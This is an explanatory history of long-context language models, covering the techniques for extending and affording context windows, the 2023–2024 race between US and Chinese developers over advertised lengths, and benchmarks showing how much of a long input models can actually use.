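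Researchers disagreed about which training data to use at this stage. Xiong and colleagues at Meta thought that the quality of the texts often mattered more than their length. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) found that an ordinary mixture was not enough, even though about 30% of its data was longer than 4K tokens, and that training had to include a larger share of long documents. The difference may come from their target context lengths, since Meta's models stopped at 32K. The 2024 paper also showed that a group with "academic-level resources" could do this kind of training.

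Chinese and American developers followed much the same schedule, training on short sequences first and longer ones near the end. Shanghai AI Laboratory switched from 4K to 32K tokens for about the last 9% of training steps, according to its *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024). It raised the RoPE base from 50,000 to 1,000,000 and kept half of the data shorter than 4,096 tokens. Meta lengthened Llama 3.1's window from 8K to 128K in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than 30 trillion tokens at a length of 4,096, then on hundreds of billions at 32,768 in a final stage, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

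The right base depends on the intended length. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) uses a base of 128 million for a model trained at up to 512K tokens, twice the value given by a common rule of thumb. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each context length and shows that below it, perplexity stays low but the model can no longer retrieve information from far back in the text. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model can use its whole window, although it is the main evidence for several of the methods that need less compute.

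### Making long inputs affordable

Rescaling positions doesn't reduce the computation and memory that attention needs, or the size of the cache. A straightforward program writes the whole table of attention scores to the processor's main memory and then reads it back. At 128K tokens, that table takes 34 GB for every head in every layer. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a project from Stanford University and the University at Buffalo, avoids storing the table. The program loads a block of keys and values into the small, fast memory on the chip, computes the scores for that block and adds the results to a running total. Turning scores into weights normally requires the whole row at once, but the program gets an exact answer by keeping the largest score and the sum so far, and correcting the earlier results as new blocks arrive.

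In a test on the older model GPT-2, FlashAttention did slightly more arithmetic than the standard method but moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The additional memory it needs grows in proportion to the input's length, though the number of comparisons still grows with the square of that length.

A very long training text can still be too big for one processor, which has to store the output of every layer. In October 2023, Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, published *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, which describes how to spread the text over many processors. Each processor keeps the queries for its own part of the text. It computes attention with one block of keys and values while passing that block to the next processor in a ring and receiving another from the previous one.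 After a full circle, each processor has computed attention between its queries and the keys and values for the whole text.

If computing on a block takes longer than sending it, the transfers add no time. With fast links, this requires about 6,000 tokens per processor. On 32 A100s, the longest text a 7-billion-parameter model could train on rose from 128,000 tokens to about 4 million. That limit reflects what fits in memory, and a developer still has to pay for computing all the comparisons. Google decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because of its high costs, according to Epoch AI.

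For a company that serves a model to customers, the cache is often the more pressing problem. In *GQA* (2023), Google's researchers shrank it with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. They could convert a finished model by averaging its key and value heads and training it for a small fraction of the original steps. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads. Without sharing, its cache for 128K tokens would take 344 GB instead of 43 GB. Sharing reduces quality somewhat, which *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) attributes to the parameters it removes.

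DeepSeek instead compressed the keys and values, using a method it calls multi-head latent attention. In DeepSeek-V2, each layer multiplies a token's hidden vector h by a learned matrix to produce one short vector, c = W↓h, which it caches in place of the full keys and values. When the model needs the keys and values for all the heads, it reconstructs them with two more learned matrices, k = W↑ₖc and v = W↑ᵥc. The model also caches a small separate key that carries the RoPE rotation, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

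The short list has 512 numbers and the position key has 64, according to McCormick (2025), a writer of technical tutorials. Across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, this comes to 70,272 bytes per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues give. A 128K window takes about 9 GB, compared with 68 GB for the largest Llama 3.1. McCormick estimates that the method needs about four times as many operations as standard attention, but this can be worthwhile when the processor would otherwise be waiting for memory.

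DeepSeek said V2's cache was 93.3% smaller than that of its earlier 67-billion-parameter model and its maximum output speed was 5.76 times as high, The Decoder reported. The two models also differed in other ways. The saving was a little smaller against other companies' models with shared heads. DeepSeek-V3's cache is 79% smaller per token than that of Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 86% smaller than that of the largest Llama 3.1.

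Compression also leaves attention's computation growing with the square of the input length. For its million-token Qwen2.5-Turbo, Alibaba used sparse attention, which skips most of the comparisons between tokens. According to Alibaba's announcement, quoted in Willison (2024), the wait for the first word of an answer to a million-token input fell from 4.9 minutes to 68 seconds.

### Borrowing between universities and companies

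The citations in these papers show how quickly developers used each other's work. The table lists one or two clear cases for each method, not every user.

| Published | Method | Where its authors worked | Who built on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RoPE | Zhuiyi Technology | Google (PaLM), Meta (LLaMA) |
| May 2022 | FlashAttention | Stanford, Buffalo | Meta (long Llama 2), Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM2) |
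| May 2023 | Shared key-value heads | Google | Meta (Llama 3), Alibaba (Qwen2.5) |
| Jun 2023 | Position interpolation | Meta | Hong Kong, MIT and Nvidia (LongLoRA) |
| Sep 2023 | YaRN | Nous Research, EleutherAI, Geneva | Microsoft (LongRoPE) |
| Sep 2023 | Continued training with a higher base | Meta | Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM2) |
| Oct 2023 | Ring Attention | Berkeley | Meta (Llama 3, with changes) |
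| Feb 2024 | LongRoPE | Microsoft, with interns from two Chinese universities | Microsoft (Phi-3) |
| May 2024 | Compressed cache | DeepSeek | Moonshot (Kimi K2), Mistral (Mistral Large 3) |

Methods were often reused three to nine months after they appeared. *PoSE* (2023), which saved money by training on short texts with gaps in the position numbers, drew on position interpolation, bloc97's method and YaRN. Developers also adapted the methods they borrowed. Meta cited Ring Attention but had each processor collect all the keys and values before computing attention, because Google's technique of sharing them among attention heads had made them small enough to send with little overhead. This way, Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 128K-token texts at 38% of the processors' theoretical speed, compared with 41% on 8K-token texts.

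University groups contributed most to problems that could be solved with a good idea instead of a large budget. They wrote two of the main algorithms for computing attention on long texts, and they helped reduce the computing power needed to extend a window until a single machine was enough. They could not match Meta's 400-billion-token training run, and the largest windows came from companies. This history mostly covers open models because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their methods. Their engineers could read all of these papers, but outsiders cannot tell which techniques they used.

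Several of the methods are still standard in 2026. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), by researchers at Huawei and Nanyang Technological University, calls RoPE "a core component of modern Transformer architectures". *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) describes a late stage of training on long texts as widely adopted. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention and shared heads work well together because sharing leaves less data to move through memory.

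Zhipu (in GLM-5), Moonshot and the French company Mistral have adopted DeepSeek's compressed cache, according to Raschka, who writes about model architectures. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) develops it further for models that run the same layers repeatedly. Some developers still use Google's method, shared heads. Raschka's colleagues report that models below about 100 billion parameters are easier to get right with it, and the Indian company Sarvam uses it in its 30-billion-parameter model but uses DeepSeek's compression in its 105-billion-parameter one.

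## The contest over advertised context length

With these methods in print, a developer could advertise a longer context window once it was willing to pay to run one. OpenAI set the baseline in March 2023 with GPT-4. It charged 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens for the 8,192-token version and 6 cents for the 32,768-token version, so filling the longer window cost almost $2 per request. OpenAI said at launch that it was still improving the model's quality on long inputs.

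Anthropic tripled the longer limit on 11 May 2023 with the 100,000-token Claude. The company estimated that an average person would need more than five hours to read that much text, and marketed the new window to businesses that needed to read financial statements, legislation and developer manuals. No other developer advertised a longer window until October.

### Autumn 2023

In October Moonshot launched Kimi Chat, which accepted up to 200,000 Chinese characters. According to Yicai Global's *Computer industry* (2024), no other service in the world accepted a longer input at the time. Moonshot held the record for a few weeks at most, until Baichuan announced Baichuan2-192K on 30 October, with a window of 192,000 tokens, or about 350,000 characters. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that Baichuan called it the world's most powerful model for long text and said it also gave better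 answers than Anthropic's Claude 2.

A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo, with a context length of 128,000 tokens, which was not a record. At the new price of 1 cent per 1,000 input tokens, a full prompt cost $1.28, less than OpenAI had been charging for a prompt a quarter as long. That month 01.AI also promoted a 200,000-token version of its open-weight Yi model, though the chat version in Epoch AI's list has a context length of only 32,000.

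On 21 November Anthropic released Claude 2.1 with a context length of 200,000 tokens, which it called "an industry first". In the chatbot, only paying subscribers could use the full length. Willison greeted the release as a comeback ("Claude is back!"), because GPT-4 Turbo had taken away one of Claude's key differentiators.

Claude 2.1 came out fifteen days after GPT-4 Turbo, but Anthropic had done most of the work long before. According to Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, the company had already trained Claude 2, its July model, for 200,000 tokens but chose to offer half that. It had found that the model sometimes missed information in the middle of long texts, and it made some improvements before raising the limit. Anthropic said it lengthened the window because users had asked for it. Only the timing suggests that it was replying to OpenAI, though having the longer window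 in reserve made a quick reply possible.

### Characters against tokens

Which model had the longest context window in November 2023 depends on the unit. Measured in Chinese characters, Baichuan's window was 4.4 times as long as Claude 2's and 14 times as long as GPT-4's, according to Pandaily's *Baichuan Launches the Model with the World’s Longest Context Window*. Measured in tokens, it was only 1.9 times as long as Claude 2's and 6 times as long as that of the longer-context version of GPT-4. The ratios differ because Baichuan's model fits about 1.8 Chinese characters into a token, while the figures imply that Claude 2 and GPT-4 fit only about 0.8.

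BestHub's *How Moonshot’s Kimi Model Beats Big‑Tech LLMs with 200k‑Token Context* reports a similar result from a Chinese developer's test of an older OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 needed 2,922 tokens for a prompt of 2,200 Chinese characters, or about 0.75 characters per token. The article's title confuses tokens with characters, since Kimi's limit was 200,000 characters.

Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had the longest window in tokens, at 200,000. If it split Chinese text in the same way as Claude 2, that window held about 160,000 Chinese characters, fewer than Kimi accepted and less than half as many as Baichuan accepted.

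Moonshot AI estimated in *moonshot-v1-128k* that a token in its own models covers 1.5 to 2 characters of ordinary Chinese text. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-long* equates 10 million tokens with about 15 million characters, or about 1.5 per token, which is at the lower end of that range. The table below applies Moonshot's range to the Chinese announcements of these months. This assumes that Baidu's and 360's models split text as Moonshot's do, which they may not.

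| Announced | Developer | Stated length (Chinese characters) | Equivalent in tokens | What users could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Moonshot | 200,000 | 100,000–133,000 | public chatbot |
| Oct 2023 | Baichuan | 350,000 | 175,000–233,000 (192,000 stated) | model announced |
| 18 Mar 2024 | Moonshot | 2 million | 1–1.3 million | closed test |
| Mar 2024 | Alibaba | 10 million | 5–6.7 million | free document feature |
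| Mar 2024 | 360 | 5 million | 2.5–3.3 million | closed test |
| Mar 2024 | Baidu (press report) | up to 5 million | up to 2.5–3.3 million | planned for April |

### Kimi in March 2024

Google raised the record fivefold in February 2024, when it previewed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context window of a million tokens. It gave access only to a limited group of developers and business customers, because inputs of that length were "computationally intensive". On 18 March, Moonshot announced that Kimi could take in 2 million Chinese characters, ten times its previous limit. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi Supports 2 Million Characters Input* reported that Moonshot described the new context as "lossless", which implies that the model received the entire text and not a selection. At Moonshot's own conversion rate, 2 million characters is about as long as Google's million tokens.

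The announcement made Kimi famous. Less than 72 hours later the chatbot went down for at least two days, and Moonshot blamed traffic "far exceeding the system's capacity". Over the whole of March, visits to its website and app quadrupled to 12.6 million, according to figures from the data site AIcpb that Dong reported in TechNode. This put Kimi ahead of Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen and only 2.29 million visits behind Baidu's chatbot.

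This growth brought the one-year-old start-up close to Baidu, but it is doubtful how much of it came from the longer window. Fan (2024) noted in *Homegrown chatbot throws hat in AI ring* that Moonshot was still testing the 2-million-character version. Most new visitors therefore presumably got the old limit of 200,000. Moonshot was also advertising heavily. An investor told Sina Technology reporter Zhou that it spent about 10 yuan ($1.40) on advertising for each new user. Chen, Yang and Ma reported another explanation in the Global Times article *Kimi爆火,中国大模型何时商业落地?*, that Kimi stood out because it looked specialised in a field of very similar models.

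The large firms responded that same week. Alibaba announced that anyone could use Tongyi Qianwen to process documents of 10 million characters for free. A few hours later, 360, known for its security software and web browser, said it was testing a 5-million-character feature. That Friday, Chinese media reported that Baidu would open a version of Ernie Bot in April that could process up to 5 million characters. Baidu did not respond to a request for comment.

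Several rivals had advertised longer context lengths than Moonshot by the time its founder, Yang Zhilin, gave Tencent Technology an interview that Dong quoted. Yang said that Moonshot had decided to concentrate on long texts when it was founded and that there was "significant room" to go further. Although the company's announcement had emphasized its context length, he called it "meaningless" to focus on the numbers alone, because what mattered was whether a model could reason, stay faithful to the text and follow instructions.

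In April, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that the industry had lately been competing over text length and that a million characters would soon be standard. He was about to release an open-weight model with a 360,000-token window, a figure he had picked mainly because it sounded lucky, according to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎直播分享360AI会员战略* (2024).

Reporters disagreed about which rival the Chinese firms were responding to. Feng, in *Chinese generative AI developers rush to upgrade chat bots*, wrote that the move followed Google's announcement of Gemini 1.5. Dong linked it to Kimi's upgrade, and Zhou of Sina Technology described the large firms as laying siege to Kimi. Feng's article appeared in the South China Morning Post and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. Alibaba might prefer readers to think it was catching up with Google rather than with a start-up. But it had just led a funding round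 of more than $1 billion for Moonshot, so it also gained from Kimi's fame.

Moonshot's Kimi announcement explains the timing of the replies better than Google's preview does. The replies came within days of Moonshot's announcement, when Google's preview was already about a month old. The companies also measured length in Chinese characters, as Moonshot had, and addressed ordinary Chinese users, who could not officially use Gemini. Google's preview may well be why engineers at these firms were already working on long inputs.

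### How rivals could answer in days

An investor in a Chinese AI start-up told Zhou that any firm could process long text if it wanted to, and he thought others had stayed out because of the cost. Summarising one novel might take 5 to 10 yuan of computing, which the user did not pay for. Engineers could extend a finished model's context window within days, which fits his claim that the technology was not rare. But his account does not explain how Alibaba could offer everyone 10 million characters free of charge.

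One conversation of 5 to 6.7 million tokens would need 1.6 to 2.2 terabytes of memory if the model's key-value cache were like that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That would fill more than twenty 80-gigabyte processors. Alibaba's model may have had a much smaller cache. Even so, it is hard to believe that any company would have offered conversations this long to the whole public for free.

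Retrieval takes far less computation than giving the model a whole long document. The software cuts the document into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and gives the model only the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A model with a window of 32,000 tokens can then answer questions about a document of any length that the storage and search software can handle.

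A long window and retrieval can give the same answer to a question about one clause in a contract. They differ when the answer depends on the whole text, such as how a character changes over a novel, or when the relevant passage uses different words from the question. Anthropic made this argument for its 100,000-token window in 2023, saying Claude would probably do substantially better than retrieval by vector search on complex questions. Anthropic had a product to sell, but the reasoning is sound as long as the model can use its whole window.

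When OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, it advertised the 128,000-token window as a property of the model and offered Retrieval as a separate tool for developers. But at the same event it also promised "infinitely long threads", meaning its software would manage long conversations so that developers could work around the window.

Baichuan combined context length and search in one advertised figure. Within months of launching its 192,000-token model, it added search and advertised a new maximum of 50 million tokens, about 260 times as many. KrASIA's *Baichuan says its new API can greatly reduce the cost* reported that the company compared search to an external hard drive. The comparison is a good one, and it also explains why the figure is misleading, since an external drive's capacity doesn't count as part of a computer's working memory.

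Alibaba's March feature is harder to classify. Dong and Zhou both called it a document-processing function, and neither described it as a context window. Alibaba advertises a context of 10 million tokens for Qwen-Long, its later product for developers. Developers can send up to a million tokens directly, but for anything longer Alibaba tells them to upload files and refer to them by an identifier. On each request it charges for every token in those files, according to Alibaba Cloud's *长上下文(Qwen-Long)*. Charging this way would be odd if Qwen-Long used retrieval, since the model would see only a small part of each file, but the billing does not prove that the model processes whole files.

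Alibaba's announcement of Qwen2.5-Turbo in November 2024 is better evidence. It presented the model as extending the context length from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, eight months after the company had advertised 10 million characters. The model originally took almost five minutes to process a million tokens, so users would have waited about 25 minutes or longer for the first word of an answer about a document of 5 million tokens. The free feature of March 2024 therefore almost certainly did not pass 10 million characters through a model in one go. It most likely used retrieval or summarised the document piece by piece.

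The evidence on 360 supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The model it released in April accepted 360,000 tokens, or about 500,000 characters, which 360Zhinao (2024) called the longest context of any Chinese open model at the time. Three weeks earlier, 360 had advertised ten times that length for its browser. The company could have kept a better model to itself, but the tenfold difference more likely means that the browser feature did not rely on the context window alone.

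Outsiders could not easily check Moonshot's claim that its model handled "lossless" input. Two weeks before the announcement, the largest context window Moonshot sold to developers was 128,000 tokens, or about 200,000 characters. A later edition of Moonshot AI's *User Manual* lists nothing larger. Developers therefore could not buy the 2-million-character version to test it themselves.

Zhou tested the publicly available products by giving three chatbots the same two bestselling books. Kimi processed 52% of the science-fiction novel *The Dark Forest* and 66% of the other book, while Alibaba's and 360's services processed 100% of both. A limit of 200,000 characters would explain the first result if the novel is about 385,000 characters long. In late March, an ordinary user could therefore load a longer book into the rivals' products than into Kimi. But the rivals' models may not have read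 the whole book, because a retrieval system that had indexed every page would also report 100%.

The technical difference may not have mattered much for Moonshot. Zhou's investor pointed out that Moonshot could not charge for its feature as long as large firms gave away a similar one. He also claimed that Moonshot had to spend $600 million of Alibaba's investment on Alibaba's cloud services. If he was right, Alibaba was competing with Kimi for users while earning money from the computers Kimi ran on.

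### From two million tokens to late 2026

In May 2024 Google extended its context window to 2 million tokens, in a model that developers could use. Alibaba followed in November with Qwen2.5-Turbo, which had a 1-million-token window and was available only through a paid service. In January 2025 Alibaba also released two smaller models with million-token windows and open weights. *Qwen2.5-1M* (Willison, 2025) reports that the smaller of them, with 7 billion parameters, needs at least 120 gigabytes of memory to process a full input. Its parameters take up only about 14 gigabytes, so most of the memory is used to process the long text. In April 2025 Meta advertised a 10-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout.

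Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10- to 50-fold. Its researchers started with 123 models released up to June 2025, selected those with windows among the ten longest at release, and fitted a line to the logarithm of window length. Their list includes neither models from Moonshot or Baichuan nor the character counts advertised in March 2024, so retrieval features did not inflate the result.

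The figure is probably too high as a measure of growth in the longest context window. The list was so short in mid-2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 4,000 tokens, was among the ten longest, and this low starting point makes the line steeper. The longest window in the list still grew 100-fold in 21 months, from Claude 2's 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to Llama 4 Scout's 10 million in April 2025, or about 14-fold a year.

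The rapid growth in context windows did not last. If they had kept growing 30-fold a year from Google's 2 million tokens, they would have reached about 10 billion by late 2026, and even 10-fold growth would have taken them past 600 million. Alibaba Cloud advertises 10 million tokens for Qwen-Long, as it did in 2024, and still recommends uploading files for anything above a million. Moonshot's K2 models, which it plans to retire by the end of December 2026, have windows of 262,144 tokens. Its newest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a window of 1 million tokens. At the company's 2024 conversion rate, that is 1.5 to 2 million Chinese characters, no more than it advertised for Kimi in March 2024. Moonshot recommends the model for programming agents, which have to keep large amounts of code in context.

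## How much of a long input the models could use

A model's advertised context can be much longer than the context it can use, because a context length is only "an input limit", as *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. Finding a fact in a long text and reasoning across the text are separate abilities that can fail at different lengths. In 2023 and 2024, developers mostly published evidence that their models could find facts, because a simple test for this existed and their models did well on it.

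### One hidden sentence

Greg Kamradt, an American programmer, made the "needle in a haystack" test popular in November 2023, when he tried it on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The tester strings together essays by the investor Paul Graham to reach a chosen length, inserts one unrelated sentence at a chosen depth, and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. Kamradt inserted a recommendation to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park. The tester repeats this at many lengths and depths and colours a grid of the results, from green for right answers to red for wrong ones.

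Claude 2.1's grid had a lot of red. When Anthropic repeated the test, the model scored 27%. The score rose to 98% when Anthropic began the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". The company concluded that Claude could find the sentence but tended not to answer from one that had little to do with the surrounding text. That is convincing, since a few extra words cannot help a model read text it has lost. But few customers would have known to start the answer themselves, so the lower score was closer to what they would get when asking about an out-of-place detail.

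In Google's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro found an item hidden in texts of up to a million tokens more than 99.7% of the time. Google's technical report also described a harder test, in which the model had to return 100 hidden items at once. At a million tokens, it returned a little over 60% of them.

A near-perfect score on the simple test rules out some failures, such as a position encoding that breaks down beyond the model's training length, as LLaMA's did, or a service that silently cuts off the end of a document. But a model can pass by matching words, because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence and nothing else in the essays is about sandwiches in parks. An ordinary retrieval system would also pass, so the test cannot distinguish a real long window from the kind of document feature that Alibaba and 360 advertised in March 2024.

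### Harder tests

Nelson Liu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models' accuracy depended on where the answer appeared in the input. They gave models a question and up to 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. With 20 passages, or about 4,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first and 63% when it came last. When the passage was in the middle, it answered 54% correctly, slightly fewer than the 56% it answered from memory with no passages.

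Some later models still have this weakness. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

Nvidia's *RULER* (2024) hides several items in the text instead of one and adds tasks that can't be solved by searching for a word. Across its 13 tasks, a model may have to follow a chain of references scattered through the text or list the most frequent words. Nvidia called a length "effective" if the model scored above 85.6%, the smallest Llama 2's score at 4,000 tokens. According to danjcleary's *Do long context windows actually work?*, GPT-4 stayed above this threshold up to 64,000 tokens and fell to 81% at 128,000. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above it at 128,000, the longest input in the test. 01.AI advertised a 200,000-token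 window for Yi-34B, but the model's effective length was 32,000. The threshold is arbitrary but not very strict, since it is the score of a small model from the previous year.

Tests with realistic documents gave similar results. Databricks, a data-software company, filled the prompts of 13 models with 2,000 to 128,000 tokens of retrieved passages. According to danjcleary, most models answered best with around 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and got worse with more. As prompts grew longer, GPT-4 still wrote fluent answers but got more facts wrong, while Claude 3 Sonnet refused more often on copyright grounds, in under 4% of cases at 16,000 tokens but about half at 64,000. A test that only records whether the model found the passage would not detect either problem.

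Chinese researchers built some of the earliest tests of this kind. *∞Bench* (2024), from a group led by Tsinghua University, has inputs averaging more than 100,000 tokens, including whole novels in English and Chinese. It changes the characters' names in the English novels so that models cannot answer from memory. GPT-4 found a hidden number every time, and Kimi Chat found it 98% of the time. Averaged over all 12 tasks, however, GPT-4 scored about 46%, Claude 2 about 37% and Kimi Chat about 35%. Kimi did best of the three on multiple-choice questions about English novels, which gives some support to Moonshot's emphasis on long texts. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), an independent leaderboard from Stanford, later reused those questions and a summarising task. Mai and Attia set it up because developers' published results did not cover recent models thoroughly.

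*NoLiMa* (2025), by researchers at LMU Munich and Adobe, removes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window. Since it scored so well on short texts, missing facts evidently didn't cause the drop.

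### Length without added difficulty

A longer text often makes a question harder because it contains more people, events or files to keep apart. In *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report from the company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. They kept the question and the hidden sentence containing its answer fixed, and added only irrelevant text. They tested 18 models at eight input lengths, with the sentence in 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. The models had done well on these less similar pairs in short inputs, so the pairs were not too hard.

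Chroma makes retrieval software, so it benefits if customers distrust long context windows. But it published its code, and the design is sound. It also found, contrary to the usual account, that the position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference. This may be because a single sentence with a clear match is easier to spot than one relevant passage among 20 that all look like answers.

Misleading sentences lowered accuracy more. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct sentence said to write every week. They added other sentences about advice from a professor or about the classmate's worst advice. One such sentence reduced accuracy, four reduced it further, and the effect grew in longer inputs. All 18 models also did better on average when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays. The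 researchers could not explain this, but it suggests that results from artificial filler may not carry over to a coherent book.

The experiment closest to ordinary use had 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered them once with the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and letting the models reason before answering narrowed the gap but did not close it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, answered that the chat history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it contained both.

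*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) instead kept its artificial inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simplest versions, but all the models' scores dropped sharply as the difficulty rose. Greater length and greater difficulty therefore each reduce accuracy, so the number of tokens a model can use depends on how hard the task is.

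### The input length at 80% accuracy

Epoch AI nevertheless produced such a number, which is useful for comparing many models if readers keep its method in mind. It used two benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench and MRCR. In Fiction.liveBench, a model receives part of a story and a question that requires understanding it. In MRCR, it receives a long conversation containing several near-identical requests and has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. Epoch AI chose the version with two such requests, one of them a distractor.

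For each model and benchmark, the researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the input length:

*accuracy = a − b × ln(length)*

They then calculated the length at which the line crosses 80%, which is e^((a − 80)/b) with accuracy in percent, and averaged the results from the two benchmarks. If a model had a score on only one benchmark, they estimated the other from the relationship between the two. The fitted lines explained 79% of the variation in accuracy on average, but the relationship between the benchmarks explained only 37%.

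The table compares the result with the advertised window for some of the models.

| Released | Model | Country | Advertised window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | US | 2 million | about 6,900 | 0.3% |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 200,000 | about 3,700 | 1.8% |
| Nov 2024 | Qwen-Turbo | China | 1 million | 57 | under 0.01% |
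| Dec 2024 | o1 | US | 200,000 | about 19,600 | 10% |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 128,000 | about 4,900 | 4% |
| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | US | 10 million | about 460 | under 0.01% |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | US | 200,000 | about 126,000 | 63% |
| Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 1 million | about 877,000 | 88% |

In late 2024, the models with the longest advertised windows were not reliably better at using long inputs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's window was ten times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but its 80% length was less than twice as long. Alibaba had announced its million-token Qwen-Turbo with a perfect score for finding a hidden number at full length. The model's 80% length was 57 tokens, which means only that the fitted line was already below 80% at any practical length. Such exaggeration was not particular to Chinese developers, since Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the longest window in the list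 and nearly the worst result.

Models could use much longer inputs by mid-2025, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the longest input on which models scored 80% was growing 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 200- to 20,000-fold. The estimate is based on scores from less than a year of releases. Those scores don't include GPT-4 or Claude 2.1, so they don't show how much of the 2023 models' context windows was usable.

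### How far to trust the 80% length

Small differences in accuracy produce very large differences in 80% length. If a model loses three percentage points with every doubling of the input, scoring ten points higher at every length makes its 80% length ten times as long. The list has two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with the date 25 March in their version names, that were very probably the same model. Their 80% lengths were about 123,000 and 13,600 tokens. A ninefold gap between two models in this table may therefore mean little, but the gap between 6,900 and 877,000 tokens is too big to dismiss.

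The highest value is also partly an extrapolation. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, and some of the best models still scored above 80% there, so Epoch AI had to extend those models' lines beyond the data. Averaging the two benchmarks adds to the problem, because a very long result on one can outweigh a short result on the other.

The choice of task matters even more. With seven distractors in MRCR instead of one, the same Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting. Estimates of Gemini 1.5 Pro's usable length also varied, from a million tokens for finding one hidden item to at least 128,000 on RULER and about 6,900 by the 80% measure, though these tests used different pass marks and not all used the same version of the model.

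Longer stories tend to have more complicated plots, so the measure also mixes difficulty with length, which Chroma tried to avoid. Epoch AI itself called the measure "far from the ultimate test" of these abilities.

### The gap in 2026

By 2026 developers were reporting results on the harder form of MRCR, with eight similar passages. Three models with million-token windows scored very differently at or near that length: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reported that the model scored 91.8% at 128,000 tokens but 54.0% at a million, on Google's own version of the test.

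That autumn OpenAI nearly closed the gap on this task. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reported 100% for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for 512,000 to a million, up from 91.5% and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison suggested that OpenAI may have "vanquished" an ongoing challenge. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reported 98.5% and 98.1% for the same two ranges, up from 66.3% and 55.5% for version 1.2. Improvements this large between versions may mean that the developer trained for this kind of task in particular. Even so, picking the right one of eight similar passages out of a million tokens is much harder than the task that launch announcements advertised in 2023.

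Tasks that require working through the input are harder. In GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of links between labelled points and traces routes through them. Agentpedia reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when it had to search outwards from a starting point. It scored 97.5 at a million tokens on the simpler task of naming the points that link directly to a given one.

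The broadest recent test, *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), compared 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. It tested recalling a fact separately from keeping track of something that changes, such as the position of balls under cups being swapped, and from learning a pattern from many examples, such as a chess player's style. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect at recall, but they often did no better than crude guessing rules on tasks involving cups, coins and a simulated stock market. Some models' scores fell by up to 80% as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

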